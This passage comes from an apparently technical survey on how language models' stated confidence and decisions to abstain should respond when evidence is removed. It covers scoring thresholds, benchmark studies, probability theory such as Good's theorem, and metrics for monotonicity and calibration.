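On the third view, a confidence score is meant to help a user or an automated system decide whether to accept an answer, abstain or seek more information. For example, a user might ignore an answer with a confidence of 0.3. So on this view, when evidence is taken away, confidence needs to fall only if that decision should change.

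### The threshold for answering

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining earns nothing. A model that answers with confidence c can expect to score

c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−λ) = c(1 + λ) − λ

It should answer if this is more than 0, the score for abstaining. That is the case when

c > λ / (1 + λ)

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, λ is 1 and a model should answer when its confidence is above 0.5. Suppose that at λ = 4, where the threshold is 0.8, a model loses a document and its confidence falls from 0.97 to 0.85. Its expected score falls from 0.85 to 0.25, which is still better than abstaining, so it should still answer. A smaller fall in confidence, from 0.82 to 0.78, changes the decision to abstaining because the expected score goes from 0.10 to −0.10.

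A model that gets the Queen claim right 98% of the time, with or without sentence 1, should answer in both cases unless the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 49 times the reward for a right one. This supports the success-based view only if every true verdict counts as right. A fact-checking organisation could treat a verdict as wrong whenever the passage doesn't support it, even if the verdict is true. The threshold would then apply to the chance that the passage supports the verdict, and a model without sentence 1 should abstain. The threshold works with either standard, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

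The confidence threshold for answering can rise when the model has the option of seeking more information. Suppose ordering a blood test deducts half a point but always leads to the right answer, so that ordering it is worth 0.5 points. At λ = 4, answering immediately is worth more only if confidence is above 0.9. The fall from 0.97 to 0.85, which made no difference when the only alternative was to abstain, should now lead the model to request the test. In general, if the test deducts k points and is worth ordering at all, the threshold for answering without it is 1 − k/(1 + λ). The smaller the deduction, the more often a loss of confidence should change what the model does.

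The basic rule dates from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on pattern recognition. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that most popular tests of language models do not apply it. These tests give no credit for abstaining and take nothing off for errors, so λ is 0 and a guess can raise the score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 20.6% of the time and wrong 76.8% of the time. GPT-5-mini was right 16.0% of the time and wrong 20.8% of the time, and it abstained on the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but at λ = 1 it would score −0.56 per question and GPT-5-mini would score −0.05. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which is higher than both.

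### When nobody knows the stakes

The threshold is only as reliable as the value chosen for λ. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for an elevator. Two readers may also have different things at stake in the same answer. The fall in confidence from 0.97 to 0.85 means the chance of an error rises from 3% to 15%, which changes the decision for anyone whose λ is between about 6 and 32. A model that kept its confidence at 0.97 because its designers had λ = 4 in mind would mislead those readers.

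If the threshold could be anything between 0 and 1, this view leads back to the success-based one. Kalai and colleagues use an equivalent scoring rule in which a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns t and a wrong answer earns 0, where t is the threshold λ/(1 + λ). A wrong answer therefore loses the t points that abstaining would have earned, and abstaining on a question the model would have got right loses 1 − t. A model with confidence c answers whenever t is below c. Averaged over all values of t, its losses are

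if its answer is wrong: ∫₀ᶜ t dt = c²/2

if its answer is right: ∫꜀¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − c)²/2

Half the Brier score is exactly a mixture of scores at single thresholds. Moon (2026) notes in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that the same is true of a whole family of measures. So an error in a model's stated confidence is harmless only if it doesn't cross a threshold that somebody is using.

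### Coverage and risk

Researchers who don't want to commit to one threshold often measure a system's coverage and risk across all of them. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is its error rate on those questions. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

Suppose a model gives five answers, and we accept them one at a time, starting with the most confident.

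| Confidence | Outcome | Coverage so far | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 20% | 0 |
| 0.90 | right | 40% | 0 |
| 0.80 | wrong | 60% | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | right | 80% | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | wrong | 100% | 0.40 |

The area under the risk–coverage curve is in effect the average of the last column, here 0.20. Lower is better. With two errors in five, the best possible area is 0.13, which occurs when the two wrong answers have the two lowest confidences. Ranking the answers at random would give 0.40 on average.

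The area depends on both how many errors a model makes and how well its confidence orders them, so a model with fewer errors can get a lower area even if it orders them badly. A model that is wrong 10% of the time and assigns confidence at random has an average area of 0.10, which is lower than that of the perfect ordering above. Like AUROC, the area would stay the same if every confidence in the table were halved, but the model would then never answer at λ = 4.

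The choice of which questions to answer depends on how confidence compares across questions. A model's confidence may fall steadily as one question loses its evidence, yet still be lower on an easy question than on a hard one. In experiments with partly hidden images, described later, confidence could be in the right order without improving selective prediction.

### Do models act on the confidence they state?

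Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models apply the threshold themselves. They gave ten models the scoring rule in the prompt (+1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for "ABSTAIN") but did not tell them the threshold, and asked for an answer with a numerical confidence. They varied λ from 0.1 to 100, which moves the threshold from 0.09 to 0.99. The questions came, in order of increasing difficulty, from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam.

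Raising the penalty for wrong answers had almost no effect on how often the models abstained. Even when the penalty was 100 times the reward for a right answer, they still answered nearly every question. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, which is appropriate because the penalty for an error doesn't affect the chance of making one. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones about as well at high penalties as at low ones.

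Wang and colleagues then compared each decision with the one that would give the highest expected score, based on the model's own confidence. Regret is the expected number of points lost by making the wrong decision, according to that confidence. At λ = 4, for instance, a model with confidence 0.6 that answers anyway has an expected score of −1, so its regret is 1. Dividing by 1 + λ gives the normalised regret, 0.2, which is the distance from 0.6 to the threshold of 0.8. The table shows results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above, with scores also divided by 1 + λ.

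| Model | Mean stated confidence | Decisions that fit it | Normalised regret | Score, own decisions | Score, threshold enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | 0.08 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 26% | 0.16 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19% | 0.37 | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 0.76 | 12% | 0.17 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 0.94 | 49% | 0.03 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

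GPT-5-nano is the clearest case of a model that does not act on its confidence. Its average confidence was about 50%, far below any of these thresholds, but it usually answered. On GPQA Diamond, at the same penalties, its decisions were consistent with its confidence 0.5% of the time.

Regret is calculated from the model's stated confidence, so an overconfident model can have low regret and still score badly. Qwen3-Next had the lowest regret of the ten models and one of the worst scores. It was so overconfident that answering often looked reasonable given its stated confidence. Overconfidence also limits the gains in the last column, where Wang and colleagues applied the threshold to the stated confidence themselves. Every model did better on Humanity's Last Exam, but all still scored below 0, the score for always abstaining. On GPQA Diamond, three models rose above 0, the best reaching 0.007.

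The team also told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain if they weren't confident enough. This barely changed how often the models abstained, their regret, or how well their decisions matched their confidence.

### Evidence that confidence does affect abstention

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence may not be the signal a model's decision depends on. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) also looked at token-probability confidence and found a strong link between it and the decision to abstain. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and recorded each model's confidence in its choice. Then they asked again with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained 56.6% of the time. A rise of 0.1 in its original confidence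 lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

To test whether confidence affected the decision to abstain, they altered it inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They subtracted the model's average internal activity on low-confidence questions from its average on high-confidence ones, then added or subtracted the difference as the model worked on new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

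But GPT-4o did not choose its abstentions well. It was right on 63.7% of questions when it had to answer them all and on 69.1% of those it chose to answer, so skipping more than half the questions raised its accuracy by only 5.4 points. Its token-probability confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90, so answering only when that confidence passed a fixed threshold would probably have been much more accurate. The prompt may partly explain the poor choices, because it falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option.

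The two studies are compatible if models use confidence to choose which questions to skip but are bad at setting the threshold the stakes require. Tests that state the threshold outright give this reading some support. Kalai and colleagues put thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 into the prompts of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and with one exception the models abstained more as the threshold rose. At 0.75 and 0.9, all four still answered so many questions wrongly that they would have scored higher by always abstaining. Models can also abstain too often. Moon reports that in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to answer if it was more than 10% confident. A blind guess among the four options is right 25% of the time, so GPT-4o should have answered every question.

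Small models seem to hardly respond to the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they abstained on 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Anyone who removes a document and counts abstentions has to keep the reply format the same before and after, because the format can affect the count far more than the thing under study.

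If models don't apply the threshold, the software around them can. Moon did this with P(True), after adjusting it on questions with known answers so that it matched accuracy. At a threshold of 0.5, the system answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right, whereas the models with the "I abstain" line answered only 7%. But the adjustment did not always transfer. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, another set of trivia questions, with a threshold of 0.75, the system did worse than always abstaining. Li and colleagues had a similar problem moving between medical datasets.

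The view that the decision to answer matters more than the number faces a serious difficulty when the evidence is removed. A threshold set on questions that have their documents is then applied to a new kind of question. It will still work only if confidence drops by roughly the right amount, at least for the questions that should fall below it.

### Questions with the context deleted

Even without an explicit penalty, a model should abstain when it has no real chance of being right. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions on which a model should abstain, along with answerable ones for comparison. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. Other questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion.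 The main measure is how often a model abstains on these questions. A small language model judged whether each response abstained, which could mean declining, asking for clarification or expressing uncertainty. Its judgements agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Three of the 20 datasets are evidence ablations in the sense used here. Kirichenko and colleagues took problems from GSM8K, GPQA and the mathematics part of MMLU, another collection of exam questions, and deleted everything before the final question. A problem about a shopping trip might become "How much did she spend in total?"

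The researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, and how often the models abstained varied enormously between datasets. They abstained almost every time on one collection of unanswerable questions, and almost never on a set of medical cases with missing details. Size made little difference, with Llama 3.1 doing about as well at 8 billion parameters as at 405 billion. Training models to reason at length made them abstain less. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from, including in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training is meant to improve. When the researchers let one of them reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but it abstained no more often on the stripped GSM8K problems and less often on another set of unanswerable mathematics problems.

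The written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out, and sometimes the model made up the missing context and solved the resulting problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also finds that reasoning models internally register that a problem has no solution and then fail to abstain. So the models, like GPT-5-nano, sometimes had the information they needed to decide well whether to answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped. Current models may do better or worse than these, since reasoning methods and abstention training have changed. *TIAR* (2026) still uses the benchmark to evaluate one method of abstention training, and a later section discusses what such training achieves.

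AbstentionBench also has the evidence-based standard built in. If a model answered the stripped version of a GSM8K problem correctly because it had memorised the original, the benchmark would count the answer as a failure to abstain, whereas the scoring rule at the start of this section would give it a point.

### Removing the answer instead of the evidence

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, August 2026) seems at first to test the same thing. The researchers took 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", and counted choosing it as a correct abstention.

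| Model | Accuracy, original options | Abstention after the swap | Stated confidence before | Stated confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 38.2% | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 36.8% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 23.8% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0% | 15.6% | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Every model abstained less than 40% of the time, and the two small open models became more confident. But the averages after the swap include confidence in abstentions as well as in wrong answers, so part of that confidence may have been justified.

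The swap removes the correct answer from the options but leaves every symptom and test result in the question. A model that could work out the answer before still can, but it can no longer choose it. The new option is false, because the information does determine the correct answer. Read literally, all four options are false, so a model might reasonably choose the nearest diagnosis. That could be why GPT-5, the most accurate of the five models, abstained half as often as GPT-4o. The study shows that models tend to pick an answer when none of the options is right, but it doesn't test what they would do if the biopsy result were removed.

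GPT-5 made worse decisions about when to answer than GPT-4o, but its confidence scores were more useful for screening out wrong answers. GPT-5 answered 80.8% of the altered questions wrongly, compared with 61.8% for GPT-4o. But the share of questions answered wrongly with confidence above 0.8 was only 18.6% for GPT-5, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. A hospital that discarded every answer with confidence below 0.8, the threshold for λ = 4, would have been much safer with GPT-5.

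### How often models guess without documents

When a model is given a question without documents, it has only its memory, and if that fails it can guess or abstain. On SimpleQA, o4-mini gave a wrong answer to 97% of the questions it didn't get right and abstained on the other 3%. The wrong-answer rate on the same measure was 25% for GPT-5-mini. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar test with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, uses a score that rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones.

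The guessing rate depends on the instructions as well as the model. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini not to abstain, its rate on SimpleQA rose from 25% to 98%. It got 21.8% of all questions right instead of 16.0%, but 76.7% wrong instead of 20.8%. Only about one in ten of the extra guesses was right, so they would improve its score only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about a tenth of the credit for a right one.

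A model with a lower guessing rate can still have a higher error rate. A model that gets 80% of the questions right and guesses on 60% of the rest is wrong on 12% of all questions, while one that gets 40% right and guesses on 25% of the rest is wrong on 15%. The guessing rate also leaves out lucky guesses, because they count as correct answers.

A model that abstains on questions like these has detected a gap in its memory, but it might behave quite differently when given a passage that lacks the sentence needed to answer. The older models that Joren and colleagues tested abstained less when they were given documents, even insufficient ones.

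## When probability theory requires confidence to fall

The rules of probability determine how a reasoner's confidence with a piece of evidence must relate to its confidence without it. They apply to any starting evidence and any standard of a right answer, so they do not settle which of these three views is right. Philosophers call a reasoner coherent if its confidences obey these rules. A coherent reasoner learns by conditionalising, which means that once it learns e, its confidence in h becomes P(h | e), the probability it already gave h on the assumption that e is true.

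For a single fixed answer the requirement is simple. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, state it before testing language models against it. Evidence e confirms hypothesis h if

P(h | e, θ) > P(h | θ)

where θ is the background information. Taking e away must then lower confidence in h. If e counted against h, taking it away must raise confidence in h, and if e was irrelevant, confidence should stay the same.

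The size of the fall depends on θ. Suppose sentence 1 of the Queen passage is ten times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. A model that gives the claim 0.98 from memory has odds of 49 to 1, and the sentence raises them to 490 to 1, a confidence of 0.998. Deleting the sentence should lower this model's confidence by only 0.018. A model with no information about the band that started at 0.5 would reach 0.91 with the sentence, so deleting it should lower that model's confidence by 0.41. Both models are coherent, so a small fall after a deletion doesn't prove that a model failed to use the evidence.

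### The average effect of hiding a test result

When a question has several possible answers, losing evidence can change which one is best. Consider a disease that 20% of patients have, and a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 (it is positive for 90% of patients with the disease) and a specificity of 0.8 (it is negative for 80% of patients without it). In 100 typical patients, the results are:

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
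|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No disease | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

After a positive result, a coherent reasoner's confidence that the patient has the disease is 18/34, or 0.53. After a negative result it is 2/66, or 0.03. Weighted by how often each result occurs, these average 0.20, which is also the confidence without the test. The same holds for any hypothesis and any evidence:

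Σₑ P(e) × P(h | e) = P(h)

The sum covers every result the test could give. If a reasoner expected tomorrow's result to raise, on average, its confidence that the disease is present, it would have grounds to raise that confidence today. Hiding the result therefore cannot change average confidence in a fixed hypothesis.

Average confidence in the best answer can change. With the test, the reasoner can choose the larger number in each column of the table. It answers "disease" after a positive result, which is right for 18 patients, and "no disease" after a negative one, which is right for 64. Its average confidence is 0.82. Without the test it has to give all 100 patients the same answer, so the best it can do is the larger row total, and its confidence is 0.80. Adding up the largest number in each column can never give less than the largest row total. In other words, the average of a maximum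 is at least the maximum of the average:

Σₑ P(e) × maxₕ P(h | e) ≥ maxₕ P(h)

So a coherent reasoner cannot expect its confidence in its best answer to rise, on average, when it loses evidence.

In a single case, that confidence can rise a lot. For the 34 patients who tested positive, hiding the result raises confidence from 0.53 to 0.80 and changes the answer from "disease" to "no disease". For the other 66, confidence falls from 0.97 to 0.80. The rises cancel most of the falls, so the average fall is 0.02.

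The reasoner has not made a mistake in the 34 cases. Only 16 of those patients are free of the disease, so 0.80 is much too high for them as a group. But without the results the reasoner cannot tell who is in the group, and 0.80 is correct across all 100 patients. Monotonicity, the requirement that confidence never rise when relevant evidence disappears, is therefore too strict for single cases.

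Average confidence may also stay the same. If only 10% of patients have the disease, "no disease" remains the better answer even after a positive result. Confidence in that answer is 0.67 after a positive result and 0.99 after a negative one. The average across patients is 0.90, the same as without the test. Removing the test lowers average confidence only if some possible result would change the answer.

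### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved a more general result in a three-page note in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and the problem behind it. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Suppose we know the champion jockey will ride a horse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given that fact alone, and another once we add everything else we know about the race. Each is correct relative to its evidence, so Ayer's question is why the second is a better guide to betting.

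Good's answer was that a bettor who can make a free observation should expect to do at least as well by looking first as by betting immediately, and better if some possible result would change the bet. The proof uses the same step as the one from columns to row totals above, but it covers the expected value of any act, so it also applies when a model can abstain.

The test is worth far more than 0.02 when the reasoner can abstain. With the earlier penalty of four points for a wrong answer, the threshold for answering is 0.8. Without the test, the reasoner's confidence is exactly 0.8, so its expected score is 0 whether it answers or abstains. With the test, it can abstain on the 34 positive patients and answer "no disease" for the 66 negative ones. It gets 64 right and 2 wrong, which earns 56 points, or 0.56 per patient.

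Good extended the argument to evidence a person already has. Consulting one's own records is also an observation, so one should consult all of them if doing so takes almost no effort. A language model's memory is such a record. The argument therefore supports the success-based view when a user just wants the right answer. It is weaker for Carnap's juror, because the theorem doesn't account for the drawbacks of using information that neither side can challenge.

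In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms makes the theorem's other conditions explicit. One is that observing something must not alter it. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. Another is that the reasoner must be certain that it will conditionalise on what it learns and then choose the best act. Language models may not meet this condition, since in the measurements described earlier, adding a passage often made them abandon correct answers they had given from memory.

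The theorem also concerns the average confidence that the reasoner expects, which may differ from the average a researcher observes. Suppose the reasoner above starts work in a clinic where half the patients have the disease, but it still assumes that 20% do. Now 55% of the tests are positive, and its average confidence is 0.73 when it sees the results and 0.80 when they are hidden. The reasoner is coherent but has the wrong starting probability. A language model's confidence could rise in the same way if the questions were chosen because the document overturns the obvious answer. A rise in average confidence after an ablation therefore doesn't prove that a model is incoherent.

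### When the gap is itself evidence

The calculations above assume that positive and negative results are equally likely to go missing. Suppose instead that staff take half of the positive results out of the files to show a specialist, but only 5% of the negative ones. About 20 patients in 100 then have no result on file, and about 9 of those 20 have the disease. If the reasoner knows about this practice, its confidence in "no disease" for a patient with a missing result should be 0.55. A reasoner that treated the missing result as uninformative would give 0.80.

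Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* examines when a reasoner can safely ignore how it got its information. The probability of receiving that information must be the same in every situation consistent with it, a condition statisticians call coarsening at random. In the clinic, positive and negative results would have to be equally likely to go missing.

Grünwald and Halpern illustrate the problem with three prisoners, a, b and c, two of whom will be executed. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names c. The probability that a will die now depends on how the jailer chooses a name when b and c will both die. If the jailer chooses at random, the probability is still 2/3. If the jailer always names b in that case, a is certain to die, because the jailer would have named c only if b was the survivor. Merely ruling out c's survival would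 give a probability of 1/2, which is wrong in both cases.

Ablation experiments often break the condition because researchers choose what to remove by its relevance. Suppose a model is asked whether a photograph contains a dog, and is told that researchers always cover any dog with a grey rectangle. A rectangle in the photograph is then evidence that there was a dog, so high confidence in "yes" would be coherent.

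After a clean deletion, the model may not know that anything is missing. A medical file that doesn't mention a test usually means that no doctor thought one was necessary. If only 7% of untested patients have the disease and someone deletes a positive result without leaving a trace, a coherent reasoner will treat the patient as untested and give "no disease" a confidence of 0.93. The deletion has replaced a positive test with the apparent absence of a test, which is also evidence. Good's theorem doesn't cover this change because it compares having a result with knowingly going without one.

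Telling the model that a result is missing would help, but the model would also need information about why it is missing. Grünwald and Halpern point out that a reasoner often lacks this information. The prisoner, for example, can't tell how the jailer chooses between two true answers. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes rules for cases where the simple calculation is wrong and the reasoner doesn't know enough to do the correct one.

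### The balance and the weight of evidence

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of evidence from its weight. The balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence determines the probability, while the weight is the total amount of relevant evidence. New relevant evidence may raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but in Keynes's account it always adds weight. Losing relevant evidence therefore always reduces weight, whatever happens to the probability.

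Keynes compared two urns. The first contains equal numbers of black and white balls. The proportions in the second are unknown, and a ball drawn from it is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 for both urns, but the weight of evidence behind it is greater for the first.

Suppose every proportion of white balls in the second urn is equally likely at the start. Someone draws ten balls, replacing each one, and records five white and five black. The probability that the next ball is white is 1/2 with or without this record, so losing the record should not change a coherent reasoner's confidence. But the loss makes that confidence more sensitive to new evidence. If the next ball is white, the probability that the one after it is white rises to 0.67 without the record, compared with 0.54 with it.

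The philosopher James Joyce, in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), explains weight in terms of this kind of stability. As weight increases, a reasoner's confidence usually becomes more concentrated on particular values of the underlying chance, here the proportion of white balls, and new evidence moves it less. The standard deviation of the reasoner's estimate of the proportion is 0.14 with the record of ten draws and 0.29 without it. Keynes had warned that this spread is an imperfect guide to weight, because new evidence can rule out the middle of a range and leave only the extremes. On Joyce's account, a coherent reasoner's probabilities reflect weight when many of them are taken together, but the single figure of 1/2 for "white" does not. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had already argued, in *The Probability of Induction* (1878), that describing a belief properly takes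 two numbers, one for the probability and one for the amount of knowledge behind it.

Keynes doubted that weight had much practical importance, because he could not think of a clear case in which it should affect a decision. But he used the idea again in his *General Theory*, where he noted that "very uncertain" did not mean "very improbable" (*Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments*, 1990).

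The doubt is reasonable for an immediate decision, since a bet on white has the same expected value with either urn. But weight matters if there is time to learn more. Suppose a player can see one extra draw before guessing the colour of the next ball. For the second urn, the extra draw raises the chance of guessing correctly from 0.5 to 0.67 without the record and to 0.54 with it. For the first urn, the extra draw makes no difference. Frank Ramsey had proved a version of Good's theorem in the 1920s, in an unpublished note titled "Weight, or the Value of Knowledge", which Torsell thinks he meant as an answer to Keynes.

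A model that has lost a document may therefore be right to keep the same confidence but become more inclined to ask for information. A sufficiency probe comes closer than an ordinary confidence score to detecting this change, but neither measures the weight of the evidence. For example, the player knows everything relevant about the first urn's contents but still can't tell which ball will be drawn next.

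*Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, suggests a way to combine the strength of the evidence and its completeness in one number. In its example, the evidence strongly suggests that the accused committed murder, but nobody has found the victim's body. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the accused is guilty than if not. The paper proposes raising this ratio to a power c between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the evidence is complete. With c at 0.5, a ratio of 1,000 falls to about 32.

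The adjustment lowers confidence when strong evidence has gaps, but the paper acknowledges that choosing c may be difficult. The resulting number can also be the same for strong evidence with gaps as for weaker evidence that is complete. The adjustment has no effect when the evidence is evenly balanced. For example, five white balls and five black ones give a likelihood ratio of 1 for the colour of the next ball, and 1 raised to any power is still 1.

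## How the response to missing evidence is measured

When a model loses a piece of evidence, its confidence in any single case can rise, fall or stay the same without violating the laws of probability. Testing a model therefore requires a more definite standard, and the literature contains four, given here from least to most strict. The first is that confidence should fall on average as evidence disappears. The second is that it should never rise within a case. The third is that it should change by as much as the model's success rate does. The fourth is that the model should withdraw its answer as soon as the support for it is gone.

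These standards can conflict, as with the Queen claim when sentence 1 is removed. Confidence that tracks success can stay high, but the withdrawal standard requires the model to give up its verdict.

The measures are easier to compare using an invented case in which a question loses its evidence in four steps. The table shows how often the model answers correctly at each stage, along with two possible confidence scores.

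| | All evidence | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score A | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Score B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Score B follows the success rate closely. Score A barely moves, and it ends at 0.91 when the model is right one time in ten. A useful measure should rank B above A.

### Whether confidence falls on average

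The simplest measure is the mean fall in confidence over N questions:

mean fall = (1/N) × Σ (confidence with the evidence − confidence without it)

From the first stage to the last, A's mean confidence falls by 0.04 and B's falls by 0.80, as does the success rate. However, rises and falls on individual questions cancel out in the mean. If confidence falls by 0.5 on half the questions and rises by 0.3 on the other half, the mean falls by 0.1, just as it would if confidence fell by 0.1 on every question.

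In *When Evidence Vanishes*, Lan, Ma and colleagues (2026) use multiple-choice questions about medical images. They measure how far a margin drops when they mask the relevant part of the image. The margin is the log probability of the correct option minus the log probability of the strongest wrong option, and it can change even when the chosen answer stays the same. With two options, for example, the margin drops by 1.79 if the probability of the correct one falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

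A drop in the margin is hard to translate into a loss of confidence. Few users would care about a fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.99, but it lowers the margin by 2.31, more than a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 does. The margin is also calculated for the correct answer, so it doesn't measure the model's confidence in a wrong answer.

### Whether confidence ever rises

Muhamath counts how often confidence moves in the wrong direction. With five stages there are four steps, and the evidence monotonicity violation rate is the share of steps at which confidence rises:

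violation rate = (1/4N) × (number of steps, over all N cases, at which confidence rises after evidence is lost)

Zhang and colleagues use Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of stages in a case and not just neighbouring ones. A pair is concordant if confidence is higher at the stage with more evidence and discordant if it is lower. For a case with L stages,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (L(L − 1)/2)

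A value of 1 means that confidence always rises as evidence accumulates, and 0 means that there is no overall trend.

Both measures rank A above B, although B is the better score. A has a violation rate of 0 and a τ of 1. B has a violation rate of 0.25 and a τ of 0.8, because its confidence rises by 0.02 at the first step. Neither formula considers the size of a change, so both penalize B for this trivial rise and neither penalizes A for falling by no more than 0.04.

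A score that never changes has no violations, since a tie isn't a rise, but adding tiny random variations makes about half its steps go up. This happened in Muhamath's control, which covered an irrelevant part of each picture. Average confidence hardly moved, yet the violation rate was 0.528, compared with 0.434 when the rectangle covered the object in question. Someone who looked only at the violation rates might conclude that hiding the irrelevant region had done more damage.

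Kendall's τ is less sensitive to small reversals. Confidence scores of 0.90, 0.50, 0.51, 0.10 and 0.11 have a violation rate of 0.5, no better than noise, but a τ of 0.6. Some studies also report the share of cases with at least one violation, which depends on the number of steps. If each step independently has a 20% chance of raising confidence, 59% of four-step cases will contain at least one rise.

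The obvious remedy is to report the size of the changes too. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (2026) does this for a related problem, testing whether automatic evaluators give a claim less support when it is worded more strongly than its evidence justifies. It reports the share of pairs in which the overstated claim gets at least as much support as the careful one, and the average difference in support between the two. A tie counts as a violation, so an evaluator can't get a perfect result by giving every claim the same score.

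Each stage should also hide everything the previous stage hid, so that it leaves less evidence. Comparing a patient's history plus an X-ray with the history plus a blood test can't test monotonicity, because neither set of evidence contains the other. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* uses nested masks on written reasoning, hiding from 0% to 100% of it. The study repeats the partial masks with three random selections and averages the results, because the effect of hiding a quarter of the text depends on which quarter is hidden.

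The model may also change its answer partway through. A player who guesses Jakarta with 0.6 confidence and then, after another clue, guesses Bogor with 0.5 has not necessarily mishandled the clue. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate τ twice, once for the model's current answer and once for the true answer, and every method does better on the true answer. The set-up in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) would avoid the problem for multiple-choice questions. It asks for the model's confidence in each of the four options in turn, so a researcher could follow a single option throughout an ablation.

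### Whether confidence changes as much as success

This standard is the sensitivity condition of Li and colleagues. To test it, they take every pair of evidence states for a problem and calculate Δc, the change in confidence, and Δp, the change in the success rate. They then combine the pairs in two ways:

change correlation = correlation between Δc and Δp

mean error of changes = average of |Δc − Δp|

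On the five-stage case, A's mean error of changes is 0.46 and B's is 0.01, so B is clearly the better score by this measure. The change correlation is 1.00 for B but a surprisingly good 0.80 for A. This is because A's tiny falls are somewhat larger between the stages where success falls most, and correlation doesn't depend on scale. Multiplying A's falls by twenty would leave the correlation at 0.80. The correlation does have the advantage of not rewarding a confidence that rises by the same amount whatever evidence is added.

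The mean error has a different weakness. When success hardly changes, it favours scores that hardly change either. For one model on one of Li and colleagues' medical datasets, success changed by at most 0.1 in about three quarters of the pairs. The model's stated confidence had a slightly lower mean error than the confidence trained to follow the evidence, but only about half the change correlation (0.25 compared with 0.47). Sampling noise also inflates the mean error. With ten answers per state and a true success probability of 0.5 in both states, even a perfect confidence score would have a mean error of about 0.18. The noise is much smaller when success is close to 0 or 1.

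Neither measure detects a constant error. A confidence that is always 0.3 too high changes by exactly the right amount. Zhang and colleagues cover this gap with a calibration error computed separately for each level of information. They divide the turn number by the length of the dialogue, so that turn 3 of 6 and turn 5 of 10 both count as halfway, and sort the results into B levels:

calibration error by information level = (1/B) × Σ |accuracy at the level − average confidence at the level|

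If the figures in the five-stage table were averages over many questions, this error would be 0.43 for A and 0.008 for B.

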